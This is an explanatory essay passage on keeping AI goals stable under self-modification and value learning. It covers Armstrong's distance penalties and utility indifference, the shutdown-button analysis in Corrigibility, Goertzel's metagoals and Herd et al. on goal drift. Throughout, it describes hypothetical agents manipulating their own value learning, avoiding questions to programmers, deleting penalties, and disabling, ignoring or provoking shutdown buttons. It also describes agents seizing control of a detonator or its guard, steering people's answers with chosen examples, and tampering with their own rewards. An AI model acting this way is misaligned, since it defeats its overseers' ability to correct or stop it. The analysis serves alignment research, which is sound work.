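Armstrong accepts that people's starting values aren't precise, but he thinks we can still tell that some values are further from them than others. A paperclip maximiser is very far away and a money maximiser is quite far. A future in which recognisable humans do recognisably human things is much closer.

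To calculate a penalty, an agent needs a measure of distance, such as d(U, V), the amount of U lost when an agent that maximises V replaces one that maximises U. This measure apparently comes from Armstrong himself. Suppose an agent looks after a forest and has three options, which its original values and two possible revisions score differently:

| Values | Leave the forest alone | Add a visitor centre | Replace it with a theme park |
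|---|---|---|---|
| U (original) | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| V (revision) | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| W (revision) | 0 | 9 | 10 |

An agent with values V would build the visitor centre, so d(U, V) = 10 − 9 = 1. An agent with values W would build the theme park, so d(U, W) = 10 − 0 = 10. If the limit were 3, the agent could adopt V but not W.

As with the steps towards squiggles, the limit holds only if the agent always measures from its original values. Moving from V to W also has a distance of 1, because V scores the theme park at 9 and the visitor centre at 10, so an agent that measured from its current values could reach W in two small steps. As acknowledged in the comment that proposes it, the measure breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour, and it isn't symmetric. Moving back from V to U has a distance of 5, so an agent may be more reluctant to undo a change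 than it was to make it.

Sotala objects that the choice of measure can decide the result. If we counted the values that two people don't share, we could make the two people seem as far apart as we liked by adding values that only one of them holds. Armstrong's measure avoids this problem, since an extra value matters only if pursuing it lowers U. But the woman with two job offers can't use it, because she has no score for what she would lose by becoming devoted to teaching.

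She may still have firm views about other futures, such as one in which she defrauds her clients. A penalty based on those views could rule out some revisions without deciding between law and teaching. Such a penalty doesn't require a complete goal, but it does require some definite judgements, and their concepts must still apply in new situations.

The penalty is less likely to survive self-modification. Suppose the forest agent has adopted V, and a developer offers it a second site if it adopts W. If the second site is worth 3 under V, the deal is worth 9 + 3 = 12, compared with 10 for refusing. The agent then has a reason to delete the penalty that forbids the deal. It would keep the penalty only if it cared about staying close to U for its own sake. So even if its other goals were unsettled, the agent would need a settled goal of respecting the limit.

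### Learning new values while acting on old ones

An agent that learns its values while it operates can influence what it learns. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that doesn't know whether it should value cakes or deaths, and gives each a probability of 50%. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which it should value before it acts.

Suppose the agent judges every outcome by its present, divided values, which assign 0.5 to each cake and 0.5 to each death. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth only 1 on average, so it doesn't ask.

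The agent would do better to judge each outcome by the values it would hold when that outcome occurs. A cake is then worth 1 after the answer "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 after the answer "death". Asking is worth 2 on average, so the agent asks. But if it has already worked out that the programmers will answer "cake", asking is worth only 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have been eager to ask, even if it had to give something up for the answer.

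Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function u and every action a:

expected later probability that u is correct, given a = present probability that u is correct

Asking may still move the agent from 50% to certainty, as long as it considers both answers equally likely beforehand. An agent that is sure it will hear "cake" must already believe that "cake" is the right answer, so it gains nothing by not asking.

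This rule leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. It expects 1.5 units of value. A reliable source offers to tell it whether the right option is the easy one or the hard one, and the agent expects to hear that it is the hard one. Knowing this would reduce its expected value to 1, so it would rather not listen, even though cakes and deaths would each still have a 50% probability of being the right option. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He doesn't know how to build such an agent, and he suspects the requirement may be too strict to be useful.

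Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, show that agents that learn a reward function while maximising it may deliberately manipulate the learning. According to *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, this can happen even if the agent seems to be merely updating its initial beliefs on evidence. Part of the difficulty is that an agent can't infer anyone's preferences from facts about the world until someone specifies how the two are connected. Removing the agent's influence therefore requires a finished rule for learning the goal, even though the goal itself can be unfinished.

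The safest kind of rule would have the agent learn its values from facts it can't change. However, the agent may be unable to change those facts only while it is weak. *reward function learning the value function* compares such a source of values to a read-only list, which can easily become editable as the agent grows more powerful. For example, an AI that takes its values from a town's annual vote has little influence over the result until it also runs the town's newspaper.

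Armstrong considers this a partial solution even if it works. If the agent doesn't influence its values, they no longer move towards a target, but they may still change at random. Random changes usually take longer to move the values far, but nothing keeps the values inside a permitted region.

### Making an agent indifferent to change

Another way to stop an agent from interfering is to make sure it gains nothing by doing so. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. A clever AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, unless it didn't care whether the guard used the detonator.

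In 2015 Armstrong extended this idea to changes of values. Suppose an agent maximises u until a signal tells it to maximise v. The signal almost always gets through, but there is a tiny chance that something blocks it for good. Write u→v if the signal gets through and u→u if it doesn't. When the signal arrives, the agent's utility function becomes:

U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

C is a constant left over from earlier changes. The formula subtracts what the agent expects to achieve, measured by its new values, and adds what it would have expected to achieve, measured by its old ones, if the signal had failed. Suppose C is 0 and the agent expects 50 units of u if it keeps its values, but only 8 units of v if it changes. Its new function is v − 8 + 50, which has an expected value of 50. If v were easier to satisfy and the agent expected 80 units, the function would be v − 80 + 50, and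 the expected value would still be 50.

The agent therefore has no reason to block the change or hurry it along. Armstrong proves that it acts purely for u before the change and purely for v afterwards, provided there is a limit to how much utility it can produce. Before the change, it would thus give up any amount of future v for a tiny gain in u. Armstrong says indifference requires this, but accepts that it may be undesirable.

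An indifferent agent needs a utility function at every stage, so the design doesn't help an agent whose preferences have gaps. It also doesn't limit the new goals, because v can be any utility function. Whether the agent's goals stay within acceptable limits depends on who can send the signal and what they ask for.

The agent may not keep the mechanism that changes its values, either. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study a similar design for a shutdown button. Their agent pursues one utility function if nobody presses the button and another, which rewards shutting down safely, if somebody does. A compensating term makes the two cases equally valuable. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey the button takes a little extra effort:

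| Software | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown value if somebody presses | Compensation | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button because it gains one unit whether or not anyone presses, since the compensation cancels the loss of 1,000. For the same reason, an agent rewriting its own code wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Soares and colleagues say Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Armstrong himself lists the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour among the problems raised against his approach, and thinks a small change might fix it.

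The compensation can also give the agent a reason to get the button pressed. Suppose the agent receives 10 units if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5 units from just watching the coin. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the compensation makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that its programmers would press the button.

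A designer could instead make the agent want to shut down properly when somebody presses the button. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment, such an agent would write the shutdown code itself if it found the code missing. But without compensation, the agent again has a utility maximiser's usual reason to interfere with the button. A later design called causal indifference is meant to avoid both problems. Its agent would prepare for correction but wouldn't try to influence whether the correction comes.

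### Restricting the methods

Armstrong has the least confidence in rules about how a revision may happen. If an AI learns its values from people's answers, its designers might forbid it to coerce those people or allow it only relaxed conversation with them. The designers would then need to define "coercion" and "relaxed conversation", and he thinks anyone who could do this would already be closer to solving the original problem. People rarely change each other's core values through conversation, but a very powerful AI might be much better at doing so.

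His 2015 paper describes several tricks that could pass for ordinary conversation. The AI could question people when they are tired, use ambiguous words, or choose its examples carefully. For example, many people would pull a lever to divert a train so that it killed one person instead of several, but wouldn't push someone in front of the train to stop it. An AI that learned general rules from simple examples could ask about whichever case led to the rule it wanted.

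One commenter suggested first asking people how they would like the AI to ask them about their values. Armstrong replied that human values contradict each other, especially people's values about their values.

Soares and colleagues object to a related proposal to penalise an agent for deceiving its programmers, because an agent that still wants to mislead them will look for ways to do so that fall outside the definition of deception. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. The same objection applies to self-modification. An agent that wants its values to develop in a particular way has a reason to delete any rule against steering them, and without that wish it would have little need for the rule.

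### Goals about changing goals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that designers can limit an advanced AI by making part of it unchangeable. He argues that the rest of the system would find ways around that part, or would bribe or persuade someone to alter it. Experimenters have restored coding agents' value statements before every session, and his argument is a reason for caution about that method. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving the agent a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals should change.

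His metagoal for stability requires each change to be smaller than the last. If G(t) is the agent's set of goals at time t, N is the time between checks, and d is a measure of distance, then:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)), where c is less than 1

If the first change has a size of 10 and c is 0.8, later changes are smaller than 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on. The agent's goals can never move more than 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 from where they began. With c at 0.99, they could move almost 1,000. The calculation assumes that d obeys the triangle inequality, so it wouldn't work with Armstrong's measure.

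Goertzel goes further and argues that the agent's whole pattern of behaviour will approach a single stable state. He relies on the contraction mapping theorem, which applies to processes that bring any two starting points closer together by a fixed factor. Repeating such a process leads every starting point to the same place. But the metagoal only makes one agent's successive changes shrink. Suppose one agent gives health 20% of the weight in its goals and another gives it 80%. If each raises that weight by 4 percentage points, then 2, then 1, and so on, they approach 28% and 88%. Both satisfy the metagoal with c just above one half, but they stay 60 points apart.

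People who want an agent's starting values to matter should prefer this result to the one Goertzel argues for. If every agent approached the same state, its original goals would not affect where it ended up, which is what Armstrong fears.

Goertzel describes his proofs as rough sketches and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the metagoal might be too weak compared with the agent's other goals, or rare shocks might cause large changes. Random events would keep the goals changing slightly in any case.

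Goertzel's other metagoals allow goals to keep changing at a moderate pace. In one version, goals may move by at most k between checks. If k is 1, they could still move 1,000 units in 1,000 steps, and each of the seven selves in Armstrong's story might pass the test. Goertzel also requires the agent to stay, with high probability, within a bounded set of possible systems. He suggests that hardware limits could provide this boundary, but they would not rule out bad goals, because a computer with fixed memory can run a cruel agent as well as a kind one.

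The agent must also be able to predict itself. In a gradual version of the metagoal, it estimates the most its goals could plausibly have changed. In a more ambitious version, it searches through possible rewrites of itself, perhaps by simulating how each would turn out. The search works best if small changes to the agent have small effects on its average behaviour, and if a mixture of two workable designs is also workable. Goertzel expects such an agent to avoid becoming too complicated to understand through its own search. That would give it a reason to remain predictable, but wouldn't enable it to predict a successor much cleverer than itself.

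An advantage of metagoals is that the agent's other goals needn't be well defined, though there must be a meaningful way to compare them. Counting changed words would be a poor measure, because it would have shown large changes in GPT-4o's system prompts long after the edits had stopped affecting its answers.

It is doubtful that a metagoal would last. Goertzel lets some agents revise the metagoal and even the distance measure, as long as those changes also shrink. If the measure changed enough before settling, the agent could count a large change of goals as a small one. He also recommends combining metagoals flexibly, so that an agent that keeps failing at its goals may change them faster, and one that can't survive or grow under either metagoal may set both aside. The limit on goal change would then be weakest when the agent was under the most pressure to change.

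### Agents that learn as people do

Many changes of goal happen through learning, without any decision to revise. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, describe four sources of change and possible remedies:

| Source | Example | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Someone learns to like mushrooms | Hardwire the goals, so that means never become ends | Someone must define the goals exactly |
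| Representation drift | Someone decides that cows count as pets and deserve the same protection | Let new values form by association with old ones | Values can drift |
| Motivation hacking | An agent rewrites its reward system to give the highest reward | Judge actions by their predicted effects on the world, using present goals | It takes far more computation |
| Representation hacking | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones | Define goals so that simulations can't satisfy them | The definitions are hard to write |

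The remedies for the two kinds of drift conflict. Hardwiring an agent's goals stops it from acquiring new tastes, but leaves it with no other values to act on when a concept in those goals fails. People cope better because they can come to value a means for its own sake. A Christian who helps the poor out of religious duty may lose her faith and go on helping them. The same process leads other people to value wealth or stamp collecting for its own sake, and to pursue it instead of helping neighbours who are hungry.

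Herd and colleagues think a design based on the human brain might be easier to build. They think it might also be safer in some ways, because most people would probably use great power to improve other people's lives. But they accept that such an agent would be more likely to tamper with its own rewards or its picture of the world. They don't choose between the two designs.

They also suggest a hybrid agent that would choose its thoughts by quick learned habits, to save computation, but use its present goals to evaluate the full consequences of any action, including an edit to its own motivation. Like the realistic agent, it would refuse an edit that made it stop caring about its work, and it would refuse to remove this check for the same reason. The check requires present goals that can rank the results, so it can't help the agent fill a gap in its preferences. It also doesn't apply to values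 that change through ordinary learning, because the agent never chooses those changes as actions.
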